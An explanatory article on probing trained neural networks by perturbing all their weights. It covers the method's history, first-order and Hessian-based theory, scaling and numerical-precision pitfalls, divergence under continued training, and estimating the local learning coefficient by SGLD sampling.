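# Probing trained neural networks by perturbing all their weights

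## What it means to probe a network by changing its weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets these millions or billions of numbers automatically, but doesn't label them. In global weight perturbation, a researcher changes all or most of a trained network's weights at once, in a controlled way, and records how its outputs, error or test scores change. The researcher can add random noise, shrink the weights uniformly, move them in a chosen direction or round them to fewer digits. Researchers have applied the method to language models and to networks that predict the shapes of proteins, among others.

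### Inside a small language model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a model with about three million weights. Commercial models have many thousands of times more weights but the same general design.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, spaces or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary holds 5,000 of them. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and that list passes through two layers, one after the other. A layer is a stage of processing, and each layer here consists of eight attention heads working side by side. An attention head compares the current token with itself and with each earlier token, gives each one a degree of relevance, and adds a mixture of their information to the current token's list. (Most language models also have a block of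 simpler units after the heads in each layer. This one has none.)

The last step converts the list into 5,000 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable.

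A network's weights stay the same for every text, while its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each text, such as the lists and the degrees of relevance. Changing a weight therefore affects how the network processes every input, whereas changing an activation affects only the input being processed.

The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. At each position in a text, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A model that gave all 5,000 tokens equal probability would have an average loss of about 8.5. Training lowers the average loss through many small adjustments to the weights, guided by the gradient, which is a list of how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. Backpropagation, the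 standard algorithm, calculates the gradient by working backwards from the output.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a large amount of general text. The small model was pretrained on part of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that includes computer code and legal documents. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase that starts from the pretrained weights and uses a narrower set of examples, such as only legal documents or good answers to questions. The small model was not fine-tuned.

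The network is a good test case because earlier work had already established what several of its sixteen heads do. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. If "Prior" came before "Art" earlier in a document, they raise the probability of "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. They use information about the current or previous token from three heads in the first layer. Together the five heads form a circuit, and researchers can check a new method's results against it. A part of a network, such as a head or a layer, is called a component.

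### The change, the readout and the comparison

Anyone who perturbs a whole network has to decide how to change the weights, what to record afterwards, and what to compare the result with.

Changes to the weights vary in form and size. The size of random noise is usually measured by the noise scale, σ, which is the standard deviation of the random numbers added to the weights. Other changes involve no randomness. In the main experiment of *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) lightly smoothed the weights in up to 48 successive blocks of AlphaFold2 and multiplied them by 0.75. AlphaFold2 is a network of 93 million weights that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence.

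The readout is the quantity recorded after the change. Mehta measured how far the predicted atoms of ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, were from their positions in the known crystal structure. A poor readout can hide the response. Mehta found that AlphaFold2, under random noise, gave confidence scores of 91 out of 100 to structures whose chains had broken into pieces. Averages can also hide a response. Baker and colleagues point out that a small change to the weights may barely move the overall loss while making some tokens more probable and others less.

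Any network gets worse if its weights are disturbed enough, so Mehta compared the smoothed and shrunken weights with weights that had received random noise of the same total size, and repeated the experiment on the five separately trained versions of AlphaFold2. When the weights shrank, ubiquitin stayed folded until about 20 blocks had changed (apart from an odd collapse when exactly the first three had), then unfolded gradually. Its internal contacts broke in the order of stability that laboratory experiments had established. Noise broke the predicted chain in 80 per cent of runs, against 18 per cent for shrinking, and its effect depended heavily on the random draw. In all five versions, the protein began to unfold after 24 to 26 blocks had changed.

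So the amount of change alone cannot explain the ordered unfolding, and neither can an accident of one training run. But more than 99 per cent of Mehta's change, measured by its squared size, was plain shrinking, and networks of this design may fail smoothly when every weight shrinks, whatever they have learned. The five versions share a design, so their agreement does not rule this out. Mehta grants that a smooth failure mode or an artefact of the architecture remains possible, and suggests training on reduced data and comparing different architectures to settle the question. Mehta also sharply cut the large set of related protein sequences that AlphaFold2 normally receives with its target, because a fuller set damps the response. How the network responds at the default setting is unknown.

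### Why a response might carry information

Physicists routinely study the inside of a material without opening it, by applying a magnetic field and measuring how strongly the material magnetises, or by passing light through a gas and noting which colours it absorbs. Mehta proposes the name "neural spectroscopy" for doing the same to a network. Baker and colleagues borrow a definition of internal structure from condensed-matter physics, as whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside disturbances. They consider a slight shift in the data, such as a little more computer code, and the change it causes in a measurement on one attention head. They estimate this change from random samples of weights close to the trained ones, with a separate set of samples for each head.

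In all four independently trained copies of the small language model that Baker and colleagues examined, the responses separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. This is encouraging because the method had no information about the circuit. But the signal was faint, as the pattern that separated the heads accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation in the responses. The dominant pattern, common to all the heads, was related to where words begin and end.

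Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights, so whatever training taught one and not the other must be in the weights. *Structural Bayesianism*, a hypothesis that Murfet and Troiani put forward in 2025, goes further and holds that the local posterior encodes a network's internal structure. The local posterior is a probability distribution over weight settings near the trained ones, and it favours those with low loss. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who knows which nearby settings still work, and on which data, knows a good deal about how the network is built. *Patterning* (2026) takes this hypothesis as its starting point.

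The weakest point of the analogy with physics is the lack of a comparable theory for networks. Astronomers can identify hydrogen from dark lines in a star's spectrum because quantum mechanics predicts where hydrogen's lines fall. Nobody can yet predict how a network that has learned protein folding should respond to changes in its weights, and Mehta acknowledges having no theory that connects the altered weights to the altered shapes.

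A response must also be repeatable to be interpretable. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add numbers modulo 97. Truong changed the weights indirectly, by training for 200 steps with the setting that shrinks them at three times its normal value. The response was the difference in test loss after 500 steps between each disturbed network and an undisturbed copy trained on the same data in the same order. Three repeats from each saved state of a network gave a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Reliability fell over longer periods as chance differences in the continued training accumulated.

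### From a learning rule to a tool of interpretation

Engineers perturbed weights long before anyone hoped to interpret a network that way, partly to study robustness. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989) introduced faults into the weights of an early type of network after training, and found that greater generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to saturated ones. In *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990) derived an approximate formula for the probability of a wrong output, given the percentage change in the weights.

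In the early 1990s weight perturbation became a learning rule. Backpropagation was awkward to build into analog chips because it needs circuits that carry signals in both directions. Jabri and Flower (1992), in *Weight Perturbation*, proposed nudging one weight, measuring the change in the error and adjusting the weight accordingly. A network trained this way to sort heart signals classified 91 per cent of 2,600 test patterns correctly, the same share as with backpropagation. But nudging weights one at a time is slow. Alspector, Meir and colleagues, in *A Parallel Gradient Descent Method for Learning in Analog VLSI Neural Networks*, built on a 1990 analysis by Dembo and Kailath and nudged all the weights together, each up or down at random. Every weight then adjusts as if it alone had moved. The influence of the other weights averages out to zero over many trials, but it makes any single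 trial very noisy. They wrote that their technique "measures, not calculates, the gradient". Cauwenberghs (1992), in *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization*, presented a related algorithm that appealed to chip designers because it needs no explicit information about the network's internal structure.

As a learning rule, weight perturbation still needs far more computation than backpropagation. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, reports about 97 per cent accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits, close to backpropagation's 97.5 to 98 per cent, but only after some 450,000 updates. After ten passes through the data, weight perturbation reached 90.2 per cent and backpropagation reached 97.4 per cent.

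Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, put the response to a different use, as evidence about the solution that training had found. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight settings in which the error stays roughly constant, and they argued that such regions correspond to simple networks that overfit less. Interpretability researchers were slow to take this up. When Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*, their chapter on weights covered training weights to specialise in particular tasks and using masks to pick out the weights a task needs. They discussed perturbation mainly of neurons. In November 2026, Truong described reading structure from a system's response as "an active programme in interpretability".

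### What separates it from circuits and edits

Circuit tracing identifies the components and connections that carry out one behaviour, such as the five heads of the induction circuit. Model editing changes selected weights to alter one behaviour or fact. Both start from a particular behaviour and look for the part of the network responsible for it. Global weight perturbation does not require choosing a behaviour or a location, but the aggregate response it produces may be hard to trace to any one part of the network.

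The usefulness of this method depends on when a network's response to a change in all its weights reveals something the network learned. Truong's experiment shows how easily a response can seem to do this. Fifteen measurements of the weights, the internal representations and the state of the training algorithm helped predict how a network would respond, as long as the comparison stayed within one training run. Truong then used them to find pairs of networks from different runs that would respond alike, and they appeared to beat two much simpler measures, the overall size of the weights and the loss, by 16.1 per cent. As a check, Truong scrambled the fifteen measurements between runs, keeping only their relationship to the two simple ones. In 30 per cent of trials, the scrambled measurements did as well as the real ones or better.

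## How a small change to every weight reaches the output

If a network had only one weight, a small change to it would change the output by about that change times the slope, which is how steeply the output rises as the weight increases. With billions of weights, each contributes its own change times its own slope, and as long as the changes are small, the output changes by about the sum of these contributions. This sum is the first-order response, the part of the output change that is proportional to the size of the weight change.

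### From weights to logits

Let θ stand for the full list of weights, and let ε be an equally long list of independent random numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding noise of scale σ turns θ into θ + σε. For a given text, the logits then become

logits(θ + σε) ≈ logits(θ) + σJε

The Jacobian J is a table with one row for each logit and one column for each weight. Each entry is a derivative, the rate at which that logit changes as that weight increases. For one logit, Jε is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the random number for its weight. The formula leaves out terms in σ² and higher powers, which come from curvature and interactions between weights.

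For the small language model with three million weights and 5,000 logits, J would have 15 billion entries at every position in every text. Forward-mode differentiation computes Jε directly, without writing out J, by carrying the noise through the network alongside the ordinary computation.

The random numbers average zero, so the logit changes also average zero over many draws of the noise, and the information is in their spread. Their covariance matrix contains the variance of each logit's change and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. For σJε, this matrix is σ²JJᵀ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The variance of one logit is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in its row of J. If two tokens have similar rows, almost any noise will raise both their logits or lower both.

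Unstructured noise produces a structured response, and the structure comes from the Jacobian J, which depends on the trained weights and on the text. The structure alone is not evidence of learning, because a network with random, untrained weights also has a Jacobian and responds in a patterned way.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, trace how noise in the weights travels through a transformer. Each component adds its output to the current token's list of numbers. The last matrix in a component multiplies the component's activations to produce that output, so adding noise to this matrix changes the list by the noise matrix times the activations. Later stages carry the change to the logits. Components with large activations on a text therefore respond more strongly to the noise on that text.

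Noise can also weaken before it reaches the output. An attention head turns its relevance scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and a token's share p changes with its own score at the rate p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 when the token has half of the attention and about 0.01 when it has 99 per cent. So if a head attends almost entirely to one token, noise in the weights that compute relevance barely affects it, however important the head is.

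### From weights to loss

The loss is a single number, and its average response to noise follows a different rule. For one draw of the noise,

L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + σgᵀε + (σ²/2)εᵀHε

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The entry of H for a pair of weights is the rate at which the slope along one of them changes as the other increases. The diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight separately.

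*Continual Segmentation* gives the average over many draws, and the steps are short. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) first drops the gradient term, because each random number averages zero. Products of two different random numbers also average zero, which removes every off-diagonal entry of H. The square of each random number averages 1, so the diagonal entries survive:

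average of L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) × trace(H)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the second-order term dominates the change in loss for every draw of the noise, and small noise can't lower the loss. Away from a minimum, some draws lower the loss and others raise it, but the formula for the average still holds.

Small curvatures add up over a large network. With σ = 0.001 and seven billion weights, a rise of 0.1 in the average loss requires a trace of 200,000, or an average curvature of less than 0.00003 per weight.

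The Hessian's trace is also related to the logit covariance. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) uses a standard split of the Hessian into two parts. One is JᵀBJ, where B is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. The other multiplies the prediction error by the curvature of the network's outputs, and it averages out where the model's probabilities match how often each token occurs. The remaining average rise in loss is half the trace of B times the logit covariance, σ²JJᵀ. B weights each movement of the logits by how much it affects the loss. Raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss, because the probabilities stay the same. Two networks with equal traces can still differ in which tokens respond and on which texts.

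### How far the linear picture holds

Dufour and colleagues tested the first-order formula on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion weights. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They fixed the texts in advance, each a puzzle prompt followed by the undisturbed model's answer, and drew 32 sets of noise. At each position where the noise changed the top token, the one with the highest logit, they checked whether the formula predicted the same new token.

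| Noise scale σ | Changed top tokens that the linear formula reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

Most of their other experiments with this model, which build ensembles of perturbed copies, use σ = 0.001. The linear approximation is good at that scale but has visible errors, and at σ = 0.004 it misses more than half of the changes.

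The percentages cover only positions where the real noise changed the top token, so they don't measure how often the formula predicts a change that doesn't happen. The test also uses fixed texts, which keeps errors from building up. When a model writes freely, one different token changes the input for every token after it, and Dufour and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds for whole answers.

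In a second check on 100 factual prompts, *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved the weights of layer 10 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct along the gradient of one logit instead of adding noise. The actual change in that logit stayed close to the first-order prediction for steps of length up to 0.01, but the prediction became inaccurate for very large steps.

The limit of 0.01 applies to the length of the whole weight change, while the σ values in the table are the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so noise with σ = 0.001 on seven billion weights has a length of about 84. That is more than 8,000 times the longest step whose effect the formula predicted well in Qwen.

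Random noise this long can still have little effect on a given logit because almost all of it points in directions that don't change it. Along any single direction fixed in advance, the noise moves the weights by only about σ. To first order, then, noise of scale σ typically moves a logit about as far as a step of length σ along that logit's gradient. Second-order contributions can still add up, because the noise moves the weights along every direction of curvature at once.

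### The same σ in different networks

A network with two weights, a and b, could compute f(x) = abx. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so the two versions produce the same output for every input.

At x = 1, the slope of the output is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. If we add noise with σ = 0.1 to both weights, the standard deviation of the output is 0.1 × √(0.5² + 2²), or about 0.21, in the first version. In the second it is 0.1 × √(0.1² + 10²), or about 1.0, which is as large as the output itself. The two versions compute the same function, but the same noise changes the second one's output almost five times as much.

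The loss has the same problem. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) studies learned scale factors in large language models and derives the Hessian for a weight multiplied by such a factor. Its diagonal entries are the square of the factor and the square of the weight, so the trace depends on how training split the product between them. For the two versions of the small network, with half the squared error as the loss and 1 as the correct output, the traces are 4.25 and 100.01. Noise of 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.02 in the first version and 0.5 in the second.

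A raw σ can't rank models, because one that withstands noise of 0.002 and another that withstands only 0.001 may perform the same computation with differently scaled weights. Researchers usually measure the noise relative to the size of the weights instead. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) scales the total length of each perturbation to the size of the weights before training, so σ = 0.01 means a change of roughly 1 per cent. It does not perturb the biases or the weights in normalisation layers.

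Such a correction is sensible but incomplete. Setting the noise in proportion to the total size of the trained weights would widen the gap in the example. The version with weights 10 and 0.1 is nearly five times as large overall, so it would receive nearly five times as much noise. It is also nearly five times as sensitive, so its output would move about 24 times as far. Scaling the noise separately for each weight matrix would help if a and b belonged to different matrices.

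Even within one architecture, sensitivity changes with training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models from scratch on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added noise to the weights in proportion to their spread at initialisation. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For any fixed amount of noise, the increase in perplexity grew steadily with the length of pretraining.

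With large enough noise, the perturbed models first improved with more training and then got worse, even though the unperturbed models kept improving. When two models respond differently to noise, the more sensitive one may therefore only have trained for longer, and anyone comparing them has to rule this out first.

### Additive and multiplicative noise

So far the noise has been additive, with the same size for every weight, whatever the weight's value. Multiplicative noise changes each weight in proportion to its value, replacing θᵢ with θᵢ(1 + σεᵢ), so σ = 0.01 typically changes each weight by 1 per cent.

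In the small network, multiplicative noise removes the discrepancy from both the output and the loss formula. The output becomes ab(1 + σε₁)(1 + σε₂)x, which depends on the weights only through their product ab, and with σ = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 0.14 in both versions. *Continual Segmentation* allows a separate noise scale for each weight. If that scale is proportional to the weight's size, the average rise in loss becomes (σ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ², where Hᵢᵢ is the diagonal Hessian entry for weight wᵢ. The sum is 2 for both versions.

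Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) give the first-order theory of multiplicative changes in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*. Their score for a weight is minus its value times the gradient of the loss with respect to it. They prove that this score is the negative of the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. If each weight changes by a small fraction, then to first order the loss changes by minus the sum, over all weights, of each weight's fraction times its score. So a weight with a large gradient can still matter little to a proportional change if the weight is tiny.

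They then set the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring weights to zero. In LLaMA3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights, removing roughly 1,500 brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. After they removed 8,000 weights from Qwen3-4B, it answered a math problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. It still solved the problem when they instead removed 8,000 weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone.

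These results show that the score identifies weights the model depends on, but they are weak evidence for the first-order theory, because setting a weight to zero changes it by 100 per cent and the theorems cover only small fractional changes.

Multiplicative noise can also affect two networks differently when they compute the same function. For example, if f(x) = (a + b)x, the weights (a, b) = (2, −1) and (10, −9) give the same function. Additive noise has the same effect on both, but multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 moves the output at x = 1 by about 0.22 for the first pair and 1.35 for the second. Multiplicative noise also leaves any weight of exactly zero unchanged. Since the effect of either kind of noise depends on how the weights represent the function, a result that appears under both is much more reliable than one that appears under only one.

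### Too little noise and too much

The computer's arithmetic limits how small a perturbation can be. Each weight is stored with a fixed number of digits, so a change of less than half the gap between neighbouring values is rounded away. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has gaps of about 0.008 between the values from 1 to 2, so noise with σ = 0.001 will almost never move a weight of 1.5 to a new value. Near 0.01 the gaps are about 0.00006, and the same noise is stored almost unchanged. A researcher who adds noise directly to bfloat16 weights is therefore perturbing mainly the small ones. Multiplicative noise, which scales with each weight, would mostly be rounded away at every weight size if it were only 0.1 per cent.

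Changes that survive storage can still be lost in the rounding errors of later calculations. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* by changing the numbers that represent the input text rather than the weights. They describe three regimes in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Changes below a threshold left the output identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger changes set off rounding errors that grew from layer to layer, so the output jumped unpredictably. The output followed the network's real sensitivity only when the changes were larger still.

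For one prompt, the true sensitivities of 4,096 directions in Llama ranged from almost zero to 615. The largest change that left the output unchanged was around 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction and varied only about threefold. At that scale, the response depends on the arithmetic and gives almost no information about the network. These thresholds were larger in bfloat16 and smaller in a 64-bit format.

Islam and colleagues recovered the true sensitivity by averaging 100 runs with slightly different added noise. The average was close to 600, whereas a single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave a value above 900, which exceeds the theoretical maximum of 615. Forward-mode differentiation, which Dufour and colleagues used, avoids the worst of this error because it never subtracts two nearly equal outputs.

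Too much noise destroys the model's ability to produce coherent text. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models in random directions and measured their scores in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In the larger models, scores stayed nearly constant over a range of noise, which they call a basin, and then collapsed. The basin was wider in larger models. Scores changed smoothly instead in a Qwen model with half a billion weights.

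For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, they concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01. But when they searched for the most damaging direction and took steps along it, scaled to match the random ones, every score fell to its minimum at the smallest step they tried.

Within the flat region, the model's sentences often changed while its final answers stayed correct, and measures based on its probabilities changed smoothly throughout. Test scores are a poor readout both here, because they barely change until the model is close to failing, and beyond the edge, because they all fall together. The useful range of σ therefore depends on the readout, and logits show changes at a much smaller σ than scores do.

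One can find that range for a given model by varying σ. In the first-order regime, doubling σ should double the typical change in the logits, and as long as the quadratic formula holds, it should quadruple the average rise in loss. If the logit changes stop shrinking in proportion to σ when σ is small, rounding is the likely cause. If either rule fails at large σ, higher-order terms have taken over.

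### When training resumes

The discussion so far assumes that the weights stay fixed after the perturbation. If training continues, a change too small to notice can grow. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 77 million weights for 5,000 steps, saving copies along the way. They moved the weights of a saved copy in a random direction by a hundred-thousandth of the weight vector's length, then continued training the original and the altered copy on exactly the same data.

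After 200 further training steps from the copy saved at step 2,000, the two versions disagreed on 35.7 per cent of top tokens. They gave different answers to 16.2 per cent of benchmark questions, and only 0.8 per cent of the texts they generated were identical. Validation loss, the average loss on text held back from training, was almost the same for both. In one test of 200 questions, 28 answers differed, but both versions scored 56 per cent.

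The average loss can stay nearly constant even when the model's top token changes at many positions, because the top two tokens are often nearly tied. If their logits are 10.0 and 9.9, the model gives them nearly equal probability. A small shift can reverse their order, but it changes the loss at that position by only about 0.1, up or down depending on which token comes next. Over thousands of positions, these increases and decreases largely cancel. The top token cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two.

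This sensitivity came and went during training. After the same tiny change at step 4,000, the two versions took nearly the same training steps, and all 200 of their answers matched. In a larger model, OLMo-1B, the two versions disagreed on the top token in only 2.27 per cent of cases after 200 steps.

The effect should not be attributed to what the weights have learned. The training algorithm keeps running averages of past gradients, and disturbing those averages produced about as much divergence as disturbing the weights. Across ten saved copies, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a correlation of 0.984 with how far the later updates diverged, compared with 0.640 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues had designed to predict this divergence.

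## Measuring the loss around trained weights

The more slowly the loss rises as a network's weights move away from their trained values, the more nearby settings work about as well as the trained one. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to use this rate of increase to measure how simple a solution is. They have had difficulty finding a measure that depends on the function the network computes and not on the size of its weights.

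### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for flat minima in terms of description length, the amount of information needed to write down a solution. If a weight can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without changing the loss, one digit is enough to record it, whereas a weight that must be 0.5137 to keep the loss from rising needs four digits. A network whose weights need few digits has less capacity to memorise chance patterns in its training data.

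In 2017, Keskar and colleagues found that training on large batches of examples tends to end in sharp minima, while small batches lead to flatter ones, which linked flatness to a routine training choice. But Dinh and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that common deep architectures can represent the same function with many different weight settings. The two versions of f(x) = abx in the previous section are a simple example. A minimum can therefore be made sharper or flatter without changing any output, so its sharpness can't explain why the function works on new data.

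One way to answer Dinh is to measure a change in the weights by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities, so that rescaling no longer matters. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) takes this approach. Even with a better measure, though, flatness may not be reliably linked to good performance. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), sharper solutions sometimes coincided with better generalisation, and on synthetic tasks both flat and sharp models generalised perfectly.

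### Counting the weights that still work

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses volume instead of steepness to describe the loss around a minimum. The relevant region contains all weight settings near the minimum whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest value. (In the previous section, ε stood for random noise.) The theory describes how fast the volume of this region shrinks as ε falls towards zero.

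Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is L = w₁² + w₂². A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a loss of this shape if the correct output is always zero, because the loss is then low only when both weights are near zero. The region where the loss is below ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so halving ε halves the area.

The network f(x) = w₁w₂x has loss L = (w₁w₂)² at x = 1 when the correct output is zero. This loss is small if either weight is small enough. It is zero along both axes, so the region where L ≤ ε is a cross with four arms that narrow as they extend. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region's area is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which shrinks like √ε ln(1/ε) as ε approaches zero.

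The table gives the area of each region, and the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to locate it within the square.

| Tolerance ε | Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | Cross, (w₁w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 (7.0 bits) | 1.32 (1.6 bits) |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 (13.6 bits) | 0.22 (4.2 bits) |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 (20.3 bits) | 0.032 (7.0 bits) |

The cross counts as the simpler solution because it takes less information to pick out weights that work. Its advantage grows as the tolerance tightens, since the bowl's area falls a hundredfold from one row to the next, while the cross's area falls only six- or sevenfold.

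Watanabe proved that the volume follows a law of the same form for a very wide class of models:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that accounts for the logarithms. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) applied the law to the neighbourhood of one minimum, w*, and called the exponent there the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. An ordinary bowl with d weights has a coefficient of d/2, whatever its curvature. Neural networks are singular models, meaning that some changes to their weights leave the function unchanged, and their coefficients can be much lower than d/2.

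The coefficient λ passes Dinh's test because a smooth, reversible change of variables stretches volumes by a factor that stays within fixed limits, which changes c but not λ. The two versions of f(x) = abx that output x both have λ = ½, although the traces of their Hessians differ more than twentyfold. But this invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero, and the two volumes differ at any particular tolerance.

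"Simple" here also means simple for a given architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has one weight:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. Most people would call f₁ simpler, but the coefficient is ½ at w = 1, where the model computes f₁, and only 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes f₂. The coefficient is lower at w = 0 because the eighth power makes the model very tolerant of small changes near zero. They give the example partly in reply to a critic, Skalse, who had noted that a preference for low coefficients cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. They accept this, but suspect that low coefficients and simple functions may be more closely related in realistic networks, where weights act more like source code than like dials.

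It is also uncertain how strongly ordinary training tends towards low coefficients. Watanabe's theory covers Bayesian learning, which draws the weights at random from a distribution that gives more probability to weights with lower loss. Ordinary training uses gradient steps instead. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stage of gradient training as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that under reasonable settings the local steady state, if there is one, is effectively a tempered version of the Bayesian distribution.

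### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can calculate the coefficient of a large network exactly, and nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues estimate it from random samples of nearby weights instead. They draw the samples from the local posterior introduced earlier (also called the localised posterior), which has this formula:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

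Here n is the number of training examples, and β, the inverse temperature, is 1/ln n. The first term makes high-loss weights improbable. The second makes distant weights improbable, and γ, the localisation strength, sets how strongly. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*))

where E[L(w)] is the average loss over the samples. With a million examples nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 720.

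The rise in loss can be used to count directions because every direction with quadratic loss adds the same amount, whatever its curvature. Along one direction with curvature h, the loss is ½hw², with w measured from the minimum. If γ is negligible, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh), so their average loss is ½h × 1/(nβh), or 1/(2nβ). The samples stay close to the minimum in a steep direction and spread out in a shallow one, so their average loss is the same in both. After multiplication by nβ, each direction contributes ½, which agrees with the d/2 of an ordinary bowl. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of w contributes ¼, and an unused direction contributes nothing.

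Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles training with noise added:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Pick a small random batch of examples, record the loss on it and calculate the gradient.
3. Move the weights downhill by (η/2) × nβ times the gradient, where η is the step size.
4. Pull the weights back towards w*, by (η/2) × γ times their distance from it.
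5. Add to every weight a random number with standard deviation √η, and go back to step 2.

The loss rises as the weights drift away from w*, then levels off. The researcher discards the losses recorded during the rise, averages the rest, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ. In their largest tests, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps and kept the last 5,000.

Without the gradient in step 3, the weights would wander at random around w* and the samples would amount to independent noise. In a network with one direction of curvature 10,000 and a thousand directions of curvature 1, the trace of the Hessian is 11,000. The average rise in loss under independent noise is proportional to this trace, so the single stiff direction supplies 91 per cent of it. In the localised posterior every direction contributes ½, so the stiff one supplies only about 0.1 per cent of the total. The average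 under independent noise therefore mainly measures how steep the few stiffest directions are, while the SGLD average, if the sampling works, measures how many directions affect the loss.

How far it does so depends on γ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the general expression for a quadratic loss, in which a direction with curvature h contributes

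½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

This contribution is close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ. When γ is much larger, the contribution is proportional to h, and the sum over all directions is again proportional to the trace. So if the pull towards w* is too strong, the method becomes equivalent to adding independent noise.

### From linear networks to billions of weights

Lau and colleagues first tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which a theorem by Aoyagi gives the exact coefficient. These networks only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the many ways of splitting it into several give the loss a complicated shape. Across hundreds of randomly generated networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, the estimates followed the theoretical values over the whole range. The step size had to be tuned separately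 for each order of magnitude of network size, and some runs diverged.

They then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on a set of small photographs called CIFAR10, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next. Raising the learning rate, shrinking the batches or increasing the momentum was associated with a lower coefficient and better accuracy on new images. The training loss had fallen to zero in most runs, but the coefficient still differed between them. The experiment does not show that the lower coefficient caused the better accuracy, since the training settings may have affected both.

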